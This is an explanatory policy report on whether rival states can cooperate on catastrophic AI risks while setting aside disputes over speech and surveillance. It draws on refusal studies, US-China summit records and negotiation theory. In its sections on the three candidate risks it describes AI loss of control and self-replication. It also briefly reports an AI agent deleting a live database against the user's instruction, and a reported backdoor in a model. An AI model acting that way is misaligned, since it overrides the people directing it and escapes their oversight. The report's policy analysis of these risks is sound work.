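# Whether States Can Cooperate on Catastrophic AI Risks While Disagreeing About Speech and Surveillance

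## What would it mean to separate catastrophic AI risks from disputes over speech?

Some negotiators and researchers propose that rival states agree on a short list of dangers from artificial intelligence (AI) and go on disagreeing about the rest. The list usually contains help with weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that escape human control, and AI systems that copy themselves to other computers. It leaves out censorship, propaganda and state surveillance because China, the United States and the European Union disagree about what a government may do to its citizens. Arms-control writers call this approach issue separation, or compartmentalization. The parties negotiate one subject separately while their other disputes continue. Under linkage, by contrast, agreement on one subject depends on another.

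Two requests to a chatbot illustrate the difference between catastrophic risks and disputes over speech. One user asks how to alter a respiratory virus so that it spreads more easily, and another asks who Liu Xiaobo was. Officials in Beijing, Washington and Brussels would all want the model to refuse the virus question. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, finds that almost no government disputes the biological and chemical danger. Liu called for an end to single-party rule in China and won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison there. An American or European official would see the question about him as a request for basic facts, but it is a legal risk for a company running a chatbot in China. When Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*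 (2026), asked a Chinese model about Liu, it described him as a Japanese scientist known for contributions to nuclear weapons technology.

Pan and Xu put 145 questions on Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, the four models from China declined between 10 and 60 percent of the time, while the others declined between 0 and 2.8 percent of the time. Those models date from 2023 to early 2025. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones and found that Chinese-developed models refused the same lawful, nonviolent request more often when it concerned China than when it concerned a foreign democracy or an invented place. The overall gap between Chinese and American models was much less certain. The Chinese models' extra refusal of political requests came to 18.4 percentage points, but randomly shuffling the models' national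 labels produced a gap that large about a quarter of the time, and the gap vanished when two of the American models were removed. Refusal therefore seems to depend heavily on which country's politics the request concerns, and a general contrast between cautious Chinese models and candid American ones would be misleading.

Governments oppose AI help with making dangerous viruses more consistently than models refuse to give it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) reported that several models refused fewer than half of the prompts in one hazardous-biology test, and that most refused under a tenth of harmful chemistry queries. A narrow agreement could therefore improve how models handle such requests.

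### The three candidate subjects

Weapons uplift is the added ability an AI system gives someone to make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, compared with existing tools. A model that only repeats a textbook therefore adds little, while one that tells a novice why an experiment failed may add a great deal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A model could also help an expert make a weapon more harmful, and one developer's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) counts both lower barriers to entry and greater potential impact.

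Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The difficulty is that cases vary in severity. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recounts how, in July 2025, an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) deleted a company's live database after the user had asked it to pause changes. That incident is too minor to warrant a treaty. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies such failures, proposes three grades: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Only the upper end of such a scale belongs in a discussion of catastrophe.

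Self-replication means that an AI system copies itself to other computers and keeps the copies running without human approval. People also copy models all the time, and anyone can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it at home. This counts as distribution because a person makes and runs the copy. Self-replication makes loss of control worse because switching off one machine no longer switches off the system.

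Pathogens made with AI assistance, uncontrolled AI systems and self-replicating systems can all cause harm across borders. Infected people can carry a pathogen abroad, and the person who made it may have used a model from a third country. An uncontrolled system with network access can act on machines in other countries. A self-replicating system could have copies on rented servers in a dozen jurisdictions, so no single government could shut them all down. Each state's safety therefore depends on whether developers in other states take precautions.

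Content controls can also cross borders, however, so crossing borders does not by itself set these dangers apart from speech. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’*, reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. Liu and colleagues add that a restriction built into a model's parameters applies wherever anyone runs a copy. An engineered epidemic is different because neither government wants one, whereas one government considers a chatbot's silence about Liu Xiaobo a harm and the other considers it compliance with the law.

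That common interest is strongest when a terrorist group is making the weapon, and weaker when a state wants the capability for itself. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* argues for early US-China work on biosecurity because of the wish to keep such weapons from non-state actors. The short lists also don't all match, and the GCSP article's version adds cyberattacks and mass persuasion. Including mass persuasion reopens the dispute over speech.

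### How three governments treat political content

China regulates political content in AI directly. Article 4 of its 2023 rules on generative AI, as Pan and Xu quote it, requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits inciting subversion or harming the nation's image. Providers must register before a public launch, and CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* counts 611 services that had done so by November 2025. A national standard in force since that month, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), lists 31 risks, beginning with subversion of state power, and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. It also calls for at least 500 questions that a model should *not* refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a developer cannot comply by making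 the model silent on politics.

The list of 31 risks mentions neither biological weapons nor loss of control. Both appear in a separate, non-binding document, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes control over political content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. It also treats the framework as a sign of real attention to catastrophic risks and a likely preview of future standards. The research group Concordia AI, cited in a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, finds that Chinese concern is shifting from the content AI systems produce to the actions they take.

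The United States leaves most political content to private companies. The First Amendment sharply limits the government's power to restrict political speech, and a ChinaFile contributor describes American AI policy as a reliance on markets, lawsuits and existing agencies. American models still decline some political material. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which fed Wikipedia articles to several systems, found a refusal rate of 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1, compared with 2.5 percent for DeepSeek in English. The subjects that GPT-5 declined included political discourse. The American objection is therefore to governments ordering such refusals, and it would apply to a treaty clause on what models may say about politics, whichever government proposed it.

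The European Union regulates more than the United States does, and for different reasons from China's. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate as well as the spread of illegal content. Its AI Act places extra duties on models that pose "systemic risk", which includes risks to both fundamental rights and public safety. Developers have adopted this vocabulary. A *Safety and Security Framework* (November 2025) lists harmful manipulation alongside cyberattack, weapons risks and loss of control. To get a narrow agreement, European negotiators would therefore have to drop a risk close to speech that is already listed with pathogens.

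### Surveillance is a separate dispute

Speech control governs what a model or platform produces, while surveillance gathers information about people. A chatbot can refuse a question without recording who asked it, or answer every question while logging each user.

Censorship and surveillance can even conflict. Liu and colleagues, drawing on earlier research on authoritarian rule, point out that complaints alert governments to corrupt officials and failing policies before anger spreads. A ruler who wants that information has a reason to let some people speak. Much surveillance also doesn't need a chatbot. SecurityWeek's coverage of the 2024 US-China talks on AI describes a Chinese system that runs on street cameras, chat apps and mobile phones.

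Control of speech and surveillance overlap in AI services. Under the Chinese standard, providers are to scan what users type and suspend service to those who repeatedly enter "illegal or unhealthy" information. For models that run on a user's own device, the standard requires safety logs that the system can upload when the device connects to the network. An agreement that avoided political speech could still enter the dispute over surveillance if it required developers to keep records of users. Negotiators who want to leave both disputes aside have to check each clause for what it makes a model say or withhold and what it makes a company store.

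### Agenda, text and fate

People who call for "separating" safety from speech may mean any of three things.

Separation of agenda means limiting what the parties discuss. Bengio and colleagues did this when they narrowed the 2026 edition of their report to risks at the frontier of AI capability, leaving out bias, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. Experts nominated by China and the EU advised on the report, but the United States is not on the published list of nominating governments. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) reports that Britain made a similar cut at home in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put bias and freedom of speech outside its remit. A chair can separate an agenda quickly, but one delegate with a grievance can undo the separation just as quickly.

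Separating the text means signing an agreement that covers only catastrophic risks, even if the negotiations also cover other disputes. Delegations could argue about surveillance for a week and then sign a page that deals only with pathogens. In late 2024, without settling their other disputes, the American and Chinese presidents issued a statement on keeping human control over nuclear weapons. Vague wording can undermine this separation. If a clause requires the parties to prevent "harmful content" or "social instability" and lets each decide what those terms cover, it can apply to speech without mentioning it.

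Separation of fate concerns whether a quarrel elsewhere stops the cooperation, and it is the kind of separation drafters have the least power to secure. Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that reciprocal technology measures could undermine the renewed US-China dialogue on AI. Its examples include American restrictions on Chinese humanoid robots and a Chinese vulnerability database's report of a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude. Neither concerns censorship, but either could end a meeting about pathogens. A treaty can promise that meetings will continue through a crisis, but that promise can't be tested until a crisis occurs. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September 2026 summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement, so the United States and China have no such treaty to test.

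Success at one of these does not make success at the others much more likely. Officials can keep speech off the agenda and still see the talks collapse over a trade dispute. They can also keep the talks going through every dispute but never produce a text because they cannot agree on what it should leave out.

### One Chinese word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security". English speakers tend to use "safety" for accidents and faults, and "security" for protection against an adversary. The Chinese national standard's own English title is "basic security requirements". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) chose "safety" instead, explaining in a note that the document deals mainly with unforeseen problems and less with deliberate abuse. Both translations are correct. The English text of the *AI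 Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, which the Chinese standards committee TC260 issued before Framework 2.0, uses "safety" for the risks it addresses and "security" for the principle it follows, a few lines apart.

In Chinese official use, *anquan* also covers the political security of the state, which can mislead negotiators. In December 2024, major Chinese AI companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which some Western researchers read as evidence of a shared concern with catastrophic risk. Alex Colville of the China Media Project objects that 10 of the 17 signatories also helped draft the national standard, whose list of risks begins with violations of "core socialist values". CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) likewise finds internationally recognised risks such as algorithmic bias mixed with rules specific to China's censored internet.

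Colville's evidence shows that the same companies use one word, *anquan*, for both preventing catastrophes and controlling speech. It does not show that their concern about weapons or runaway systems is insincere, and Framework 2.0, which names both risks, suggests otherwise. When a Chinese official says that Beijing takes AI *anquan* seriously, the listener has to ask whether the official means pathogens, dissidents, or both.

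The same problem can arise in a treaty. If the parties promise to "cooperate on AI safety" and the Chinese version says *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", Beijing could cite the clause when it asks for help in suppressing a foreign model's answers about Taiwan. That would be a natural reading of the Chinese text. Replacing "safety" with "security" in the English version would not fix this, and it could create another misreading. By the Center for AI Policy's account, Britain's renamed institute deals with harms that have a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and not with malfunctioning systems. A British reader might therefore conclude that a treaty on AI "security" omits loss of control. Drafters can avoid both misreadings by naming the specific harm, such as help in making a pathogen more transmissible, and by comparing the two language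 versions clause by clause before signing.

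## What have the United States and China agreed so far, and what has interrupted their talks?

Since 2024 the United States and China have agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons, which both governments published. They have also agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel, which they announced in different words. American officials also describe a broader understanding on military decisions, but the official Chinese report of that meeting does not mention it. None of these mentions political speech. Military incidents and disputes over Taiwan, not political speech, caused the breakdowns in US-China security talks that people usually cite as warnings.

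### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023. Biden also raised Chinese abuses in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong that day, but the AI talks still went ahead in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the risks of advanced systems. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official, wanted to discuss American export controls on advanced chips.

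The meeting produced no joint text, and each government published its own summary. In its summary, the United States expressed concern about misuse of AI, including by China, but did not list the misuses. It may have meant surveillance, such as the camera and phone system that SecurityWeek described in its coverage of the talks, or hacking. No other published statement from these meetings comes as close to addressing the disputes over speech and surveillance. China used its summary to protest American restrictions on its AI industry.

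Although speech was kept off the agenda, the Chinese delegation included officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China, which registers chatbots and enforces the rules on their political content. The agency could hardly have been left out, because it also writes many of China's binding AI rules. No second round followed under Biden.

Biden and Xi met again in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024. Both governments reported afterwards that the two men had affirmed the need for people to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covers only that decision, not software that detects incoming missiles, ranks targets or advises a commander, although a bad output from any of these could lead a person to order a launch. It also does not define human control or provide for verification. The United States had already made the same commitment in 2022, along with Britain and France,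 so it conceded little by affirming it.

At the Lima meeting, Xi named four red lines for the United States: Taiwan, "democracy and human rights", China's political system, and China's right to development. The leaders agreed on the sentence on nuclear weapons without settling their dispute over political values.

### A dialogue inside the trade talks

President Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 revived the AI talks after weeks of hostility. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on three Chinese firms whose satellite imagery had helped Iran strike US forces, and a White House memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" theft of frontier AI. Two days before Trump landed, prosecutors unsealed charges against a California mayor for acting as an illegal Chinese agent. The summit still took place, which suggests that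 disputes like these need not prevent a meeting both leaders want.

The summit's result on AI was a promise of dialogue. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited it with moving the subject into "a more pragmatic framework". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* expressed more doubt about what the newly announced channels would deliver. The promise did not settle which subjects the talks would cover, so at this stage the two governments had neither included speech nor excluded it.

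The broader political formula from the Beijing visit may matter more for speech than it seems to. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit describes a relationship of strategic stability "on the basis of fairness and reciprocity". By September both governments had added "respect" before "fairness" and "reciprocity". When Chinese leaders speak of "mutual respect", they include respect for each country's political system, which in China's case includes censorship. An American official could accept "respect" as a courtesy, and Chinese officials could later cite it as a promise not to criticise.

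The new dialogue first met in September, days before Xi's visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), said the session was part of the eighth round of trade consultations. Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks, but this time Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also negotiates over tariffs, led the American side.

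Because the AI talks are held alongside trade meetings, they could lose their venue if the trade truce, which expires in January 2027, collapses. Officials who discuss chips and safety in the same week may also start trading concessions on one for concessions on the other. But both governments want the trade meetings to continue, so the officials who handle AI have a regular reason to meet, which the Geneva talks did not give them.

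### "Super intelligence" and "AI"

After the Washington summit ended on September 25, each government published its own list of results. The American fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), lists a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, a next exchange "by November 2026", and a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, lists eight agreed points. The seventh has the same three elements but uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout.

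The White House also reported that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, but the Chinese list does not include this agreement. The wording on the dialogue also differs slightly. The countries "established" it in the American version but only agreed to establish it in the Chinese one. The next round is due "by November" in the American version and in November in the Chinese one.

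Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, and he applies the term to AI in general. Researchers usually reserve it for a system that far outperforms people at almost everything. Someone who later wanted to narrow the American commitment could therefore argue that the channel covers only such systems, and not a less capable model that helped a novice make a pathogen. The Chinese wording, "AI", is too broad, because it covers every chatbot and recommendation system, including those that China regulates mainly for their political content.

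Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. It is also unclear which events would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that before the summit, the Americans had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Washington would be less likely than Beijing to count speech as such a threat, because China's definition of security includes the political security of the state. Under that definition, a foreign model that spread banned accounts of the 1989 Tiananmen protests could qualify as a threat.

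None of Xinhua's eight points concerns censorship or surveillance. They include Iran's nuclear programme, tariffs, drug enforcement and a pair of pandas for the Atlanta zoo. The leaders may have discussed speech in private, but neither government publicly presented it as a subject of agreement or as an obstacle. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) discusses a summit that left Taiwan and technology competition unresolved.

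The sharpest American reservation was about international control of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". Stan quotes this remark and his rejection of any "globalist scheme of control". China's government was more positive. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports its endorsement of the dialogue. Kratsios's objection would apply to a binding treaty on pathogens as much as to one on propaganda, so leaving speech out of the text would not answer it.

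### Shenzhen, November 2026

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that he wanted the two countries to use the next round of talks, in Shenzhen, to share testing methods and create a direct channel for alerts about serious incidents. Officials could take either of these practical steps without discussing what a model may say about politics.

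Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, alongside a regional economic summit. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had agreed on the value of "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition". The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation meant to control or suppress AI.

Bessent gave a more specific account the next day, but his description changed as he spoke. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and finally that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. A drone that picks its own target in a skirmish would break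 the first rule but might comply with the other two. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, observes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

The Chinese record contains even less. According to *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the official report of the meeting, Xi called for better communication to guard against AI safety risks and to keep AI under human control at all times. The report does not mention military decisions, the dialogue or the incident channel. It uses "super intelligence" once, when paraphrasing Trump, and "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's remarks. Xi's phrase for the risks includes *anquan*, a word meaning both safety and security that the September text on AI had avoided.

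The 2024 Lima statement is therefore the firmer commitment, although it covers much less. Both governments published it in matching terms, so an American official could quote China's own version back to Chinese officials. The Shenzhen understanding is broader if Bessent described it correctly, but a Chinese official could disown it without contradicting the report of the meeting.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place as a separate meeting. The Korea Times had taken the September promise to mean the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, and a conversation between Trump and Xi may have served as the "exchange". Neither Bessent's November 20 account nor Yang and Wang mention a session of officials, shared testing methods or a working channel. If specialists did meet, their governments did not list the results among the week's achievements. Trump and Xi plan to meet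 again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

Neither side's account of Shenzhen mentions speech, but Xi raised Taiwan in the same passage as his remark on AI. He urged the United States to keep "doing the right thing" on Taiwan and avoid a major upset in relations.

### Why Chinese officials suspect the safety agenda

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent treated the military understanding as a separate issue, telling his interviewer that it had "nothing to do with competition". But in the same interview he said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington's main safety policy is to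 keep China behind.

Chinese commentators had drawn similar conclusions after Reuters reported in July that AI talks were planned. According to Asia Times, they and state media argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. They pointed to the AI partnerships that China had just formed with 28 countries and correctly predicted that American controls would tighten further.

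The suspicion predates these talks and is directly connected to surveillance. In October 2019 the Commerce Department restricted exports to several leading Chinese AI companies, including SenseTime and Megvii, over their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. When it imposed broad chip controls in October 2022, it cited weapons, military decision-making and human rights abuses. The Chinese delegation in Geneva was therefore contesting a policy that Washington had justified partly by China's surveillance of its citizens. Negotiators can leave surveillance out of a safety text, but they will face the issue again when China asks for access to chips.

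American rhetoric about the AI race makes the suspicion harder to dispel. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins," according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, warned the same month that Chinese firms might pull ahead, even as he announced a precautionary slowdown. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe, but that aggressive joint action is very difficult because both believe in AI's competitive value.

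None of this shows that American concern about catastrophe is a pretext. Amodei was slowing his own company. But Beijing's suspicion affects which proposals it will trust. A cap on computing power would freeze the American lead, so Chinese officials have good reason to see it as containment, but requiring both countries to report an escaped model gives neither an obvious advantage.

### What has stopped cooperation before

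Five episodes since 1999 account for much of the pessimism about whether US-China safety talks can last.

| Episode | What stopped | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, May 1999 | Military exchanges, arms-control consultations and the human rights dialogue | China |
| Collision of a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane with a Chinese fighter, April 2001 | Most military contacts, which the Pentagon then reviewed case by case | United States |
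| Visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the US House, August 2022 | Three military channels, climate talks, and cooperation on drugs, crime and migration | China |
| Chinese balloon over the United States, February 2023 | A visit to Beijing by the US Secretary of State, and a call between defence chiefs | United States (visit), China (call) |
| American arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | Talks on nuclear arms control and nonproliferation | China |

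Disputes over Taiwan caused two of the five interruptions, and military incidents caused the other three. None arose from a dispute over speech. The EP-3 and balloon incidents involved one country's surveillance of another's territory, which is a different subject from a government monitoring its own people. In 1999 China suspended the human rights dialogue along with other talks.

Five cases are limited evidence, and at least one other case points the other way. In June 1989, after the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square, the United States suspended arms sales and military contacts. The protesters had been demanding a freer press, among other things. Repression on that scale can break cooperation, and leaving speech out of an agreement does not prevent that.

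Ordinary disputes over censorship have done less damage. In January 2010, Google announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton criticised Chinese internet controls in a prominent speech. Beijing protested, but when Washington approved $6.4 billion in arms for Taiwan days later, Beijing suspended military exchanges. In 2020, China expelled American reporters from three major newspapers weeks after a trade agreement took effect, but the agreement stayed in force.

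The most likely explanation is that both governments expect the argument over censorship to go on indefinitely and have learned to work around it, while Beijing treats American support for Taiwan as a challenge to its territorial claims. With AI, a dispute about speech can also become a dispute about territory. If a popular American chatbot called Taiwan a country, Beijing would see that as a statement about sovereignty, and Chinese officials might respond as they do to American arms sales to Taiwan.

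The balloon episode bears most directly on the incident channel. After an American fighter shot the balloon down on February 4, 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart over an existing secure line, but the Chinese side declined. China's defence ministry later said the American action had not created a proper atmosphere for dialogue. Chinese officers have also long objected that crisis lines make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate near China, and they see refusing a call as a way to keep pressure on the United States.

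The September summit added more such mechanisms. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports a planned memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, alongside the AI channel. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the reporter that this looked like an effort to make stability more durable. He may be right, but in 2022 China cancelled military channels of this kind, which were useful to withdraw because Washington valued them.

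A pending arms sale to Taiwan may be the next test of the AI dialogue. In September, a White House review was holding up a package worth more than $14 billion, according to the Heritage Foundation (2026), which expected China to press for further delay. Trump has called such sales "a very good negotiating chip". The AI dialogue has so far developed while the package was on hold. If Trump approves it, Beijing will have the same grievance over which the arms-control talks ended in 2024. If the dialogue survived, that would be much better evidence than anything in the record so far that the two countries can keep AI talks separate from their other disputes.

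### The 2015 accord on commercial hacking

The closest precedent for a narrow US-China deal on a digital danger is from September 2015, when President Barack Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". They also set up a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime and a hotline.

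The deal deliberately left out censorship and spying for state purposes, although hackers whom American officials linked to China had recently taken government personnel records on more than 21 million people. At the press conference announcing it, Obama criticised China's treatment of journalists, lawyers and minority groups with Xi beside him, and the deal still went ahead. American pressure had helped produce it. The administration had been preparing sanctions over commercial hacking, and Xi sent a senior security official to Washington shortly before the summit to head them off.

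The hacking declined for a while. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen steeply, but that the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. American indictments of Chinese officers and Xi's reorganisation of his military may have contributed. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise, which Beijing denied.

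The accord gave neither side a way to settle that argument, because whether a hack violated it depended on the hacker's purpose. Suppose a Chinese unit copies the design of a jet engine from an American manufacturer. The accord permits this as ordinary espionage if the files go to the air force, but prohibits it if they go to a state-owned company that sells airliners. The intrusion looks the same from the victim's network in both cases, and the difference emerges only later, if at all, inside Chinese institutions that American investigators cannot enter.

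Bessent's version of the Shenzhen understanding has a similar weakness, because one government will seldom be able to see whether a person was "involved" in a military decision made inside the other's command post. Compliance would be easier to judge if governments were obliged to report that an AI system had copied itself to machines abroad, since someone else could examine the computers running the copies.

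## When does tying issues together help a negotiation, and when does it sink one?

In Geneva, the Americans wanted to discuss AI risks and the Chinese wanted to discuss chip controls. A bargain covering both might have been easier to reach than one covering either alone, or much harder. Theorists have studied this kind of linkage since the late 1970s. They say its effect depends mostly on how much each side gains or loses on each issue, which is easiest to see with numbers.

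### One package that fails and one that works

Suppose two states, A and B, are negotiating an AI safety deal. Each scores a possible deal by how much better or worse it is than no agreement, so it signs any deal that scores above zero and refuses any that scores below. The numbers are illustrative.

Suppose a safety deal is worth 4 to state A and 4 to state B, so both would sign it. But A also wants B to relax its political censorship, which is worth 2 to A and −6 to B. If A insists on both or nothing, the package is worth 6 to A and −2 to B. B refuses, and A loses the 4 it would have gained from the safety deal alone.

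Now suppose the safety deal burdens B more, perhaps because B has to open more of its laboratories to inspection. The deal is worth 5 to A and −1 to B, so B won't sign. B also wants to buy A's advanced chips. That sale is worth 4 to B and −2 to A, so A won't agree to it on its own. Signed together, the two agreements are worth 3 to each side.

| Proposal | Worth to A | Worth to B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
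| Balanced safety deal | 4 | 4 | Both sign |
| Speech concession | 2 | −6 | B refuses |
| Balanced safety deal and speech concession | 6 | −2 | B refuses |
| Unequal safety deal | 5 | −1 | B refuses |
| Chip access | −2 | 4 | A refuses |
| Unequal safety deal and chip access | 3 | 3 | Both sign |

Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, argued for packages like the one with chips. They thought most well-publicised attempts at linkage came from countries trying to use their bargaining power on one issue to influence others. But linkage could also benefit both sides by balancing agreements whose gains would otherwise be unequal. In the example, chip access compensates B in place of a cash payment, which A's government might find hard to defend.

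Sebenius (1983) pointed out in *Negotiation arithmetic* that adding a subject can not only create or destroy room for a deal but also shift the gains to the stronger side. If B lost only 3 from the speech concession, the first package would be worth 6 to A and 1 to B. B would sign, though it would much prefer the safety deal alone. So a demand about speech does not always sink an agreement, but it does when B would lose more from the concession than it gains from everything else in the package.

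A could try to rescue the first package by adding the chips. The package would then be worth 4 to A and 2 to B, so B would sign. But A would get no more than it would from the safety deal alone, and B would get less. Chips give B 2 for every 1 they cost A, so making up the 6 that B loses on the speech concession would cost A 3, which is more than the 2 the concession is worth to A.

Packages also take more work to negotiate. Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations* that both pioneering studies of issue linkage stressed this difficulty. An official who understands pathogen screening may know nothing about chip exports, and each new subject brings in another ministry that can object.

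### What happened when governments linked issues

The strongest evidence that tying issues together helps comes from farm trade. In *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, Davis (2001) examined 267 cases between 1970 and 1999 in which the United States negotiated with Japan or the European Union over barriers to a farm product. Davis graded each negotiation by how tightly it tied agriculture to other sectors. Talks on beef and citrus alone received the lowest grade, and the Uruguay Round of world trade talks, in which governments had to accept or reject a single agreement covering everything, received the highest. With other factors held constant, moving from the lowest grade to the highest raised the predicted chance of major liberalisation by 70 percentage points for Japan and 41 for the EU.

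Exporters account for much of this. A Japanese manufacturer has little reason to campaign for rice imports until its own access to foreign markets depends on them. In December 1991 the head of the trade organisation put every subject into one draft text. Japan's exporters endorsed the whole draft and urged their government to be more flexible on farming, and in 1993 Japan ended its ban on rice imports. At the 1998 Asia-Pacific talks, where each country could choose which sectors to open, Japanese business kept largely quiet and the government conceded nothing on fish. The case studies that Davis later added in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage* (2004) show the same change in lobbying.

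However, the measure is indirect. Poast (2013), in *Issue linkage and international cooperation*, objects that Davis infers linkage from the setting of the talks rather than from an actual offer. Many of the tightly linked cases also come from one round of negotiations, so it is hard to separate the package's effect from that of everything else unusual about that round.

Poast used diplomatic histories to compile 308 European alliance negotiations from 1815 to 1945 and look for actual offers. Of these, 127 failed, and only 20 included an offer of trade or aid. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, compared similar negotiations with and without a trade offer. Between 1860 and 1945, an offer raised the chance of an alliance by 36 percentage points, or by at most 23 after allowing for offers that historians might have missed. From 1815 to 1859, an offer seems to have lowered the chance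 by 51 points, although the sample is very small. European governments did not yet prize trade agreements then, and some suspected that free trade was a British scheme.

The same could happen with chips. In 2025, Chinese regulators were already discouraging companies from buying a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. If Beijing decides that Chinese chips are good enough, or that American chips would keep China dependent, the 4 in the example shrinks and the package fails.

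Linkage can also help a leader get past opponents at home. Musgrave (2010), in *Entangling Alliances*, models a president who needs the consent of both Congress and a foreign government. On each of two issues, the foreign government's ideal policy is 0, Congress's is 1, and the president's is 0.5. Current policy is 0.75 on the first issue and 0.25 on the second. Congress would veto lowering the first on its own, and the foreign government would veto raising the second on its own. Moving both to 0.5 together brings policy closer to both ideals, reducing the distance from each from about 0.79 to 0.71, so both consent.

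Musgrave examines the historical case of President Richard Nixon, who got Japan to restrict its textile exports by tying them to the return of Okinawa. Nixon refused to make a similar trade with Taiwan and South Korea, although the same American industry was complaining about them. Musgrave concludes that a president's power to resist linkage may matter more than the power to impose it. A president who wanted a narrow AI agreement would need that power, because members of Congress could demand human rights terms in exchange for their support.

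### Threats and unrelated demands

A state can also link issues by threat. Stein (1980), in *The Politics of Linkage*, distinguishes coerced and threat-induced linkage from mutual linkage, in which both states escape an outcome that each likes less than some available alternative. A threat works by making it worse to have no agreement. Suppose A threatens sanctions worth −3 to B unless B accepts both the safety deal and the speech concession. Accepting both is worth −2 to B, so it signs.

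But B will question whether A would carry out its threat. Sanctions usually hurt the country that imposes them too, say by 1. Once B had refused, A could either impose sanctions and get −1 or drop the speech demand and get 4. To make the threat credible, A therefore needs something that stops it from dropping the demand, such as a law. And if the threat does work, B will be in an agreement it doesn't want, and it will leave as soon as it can bear the sanctions.

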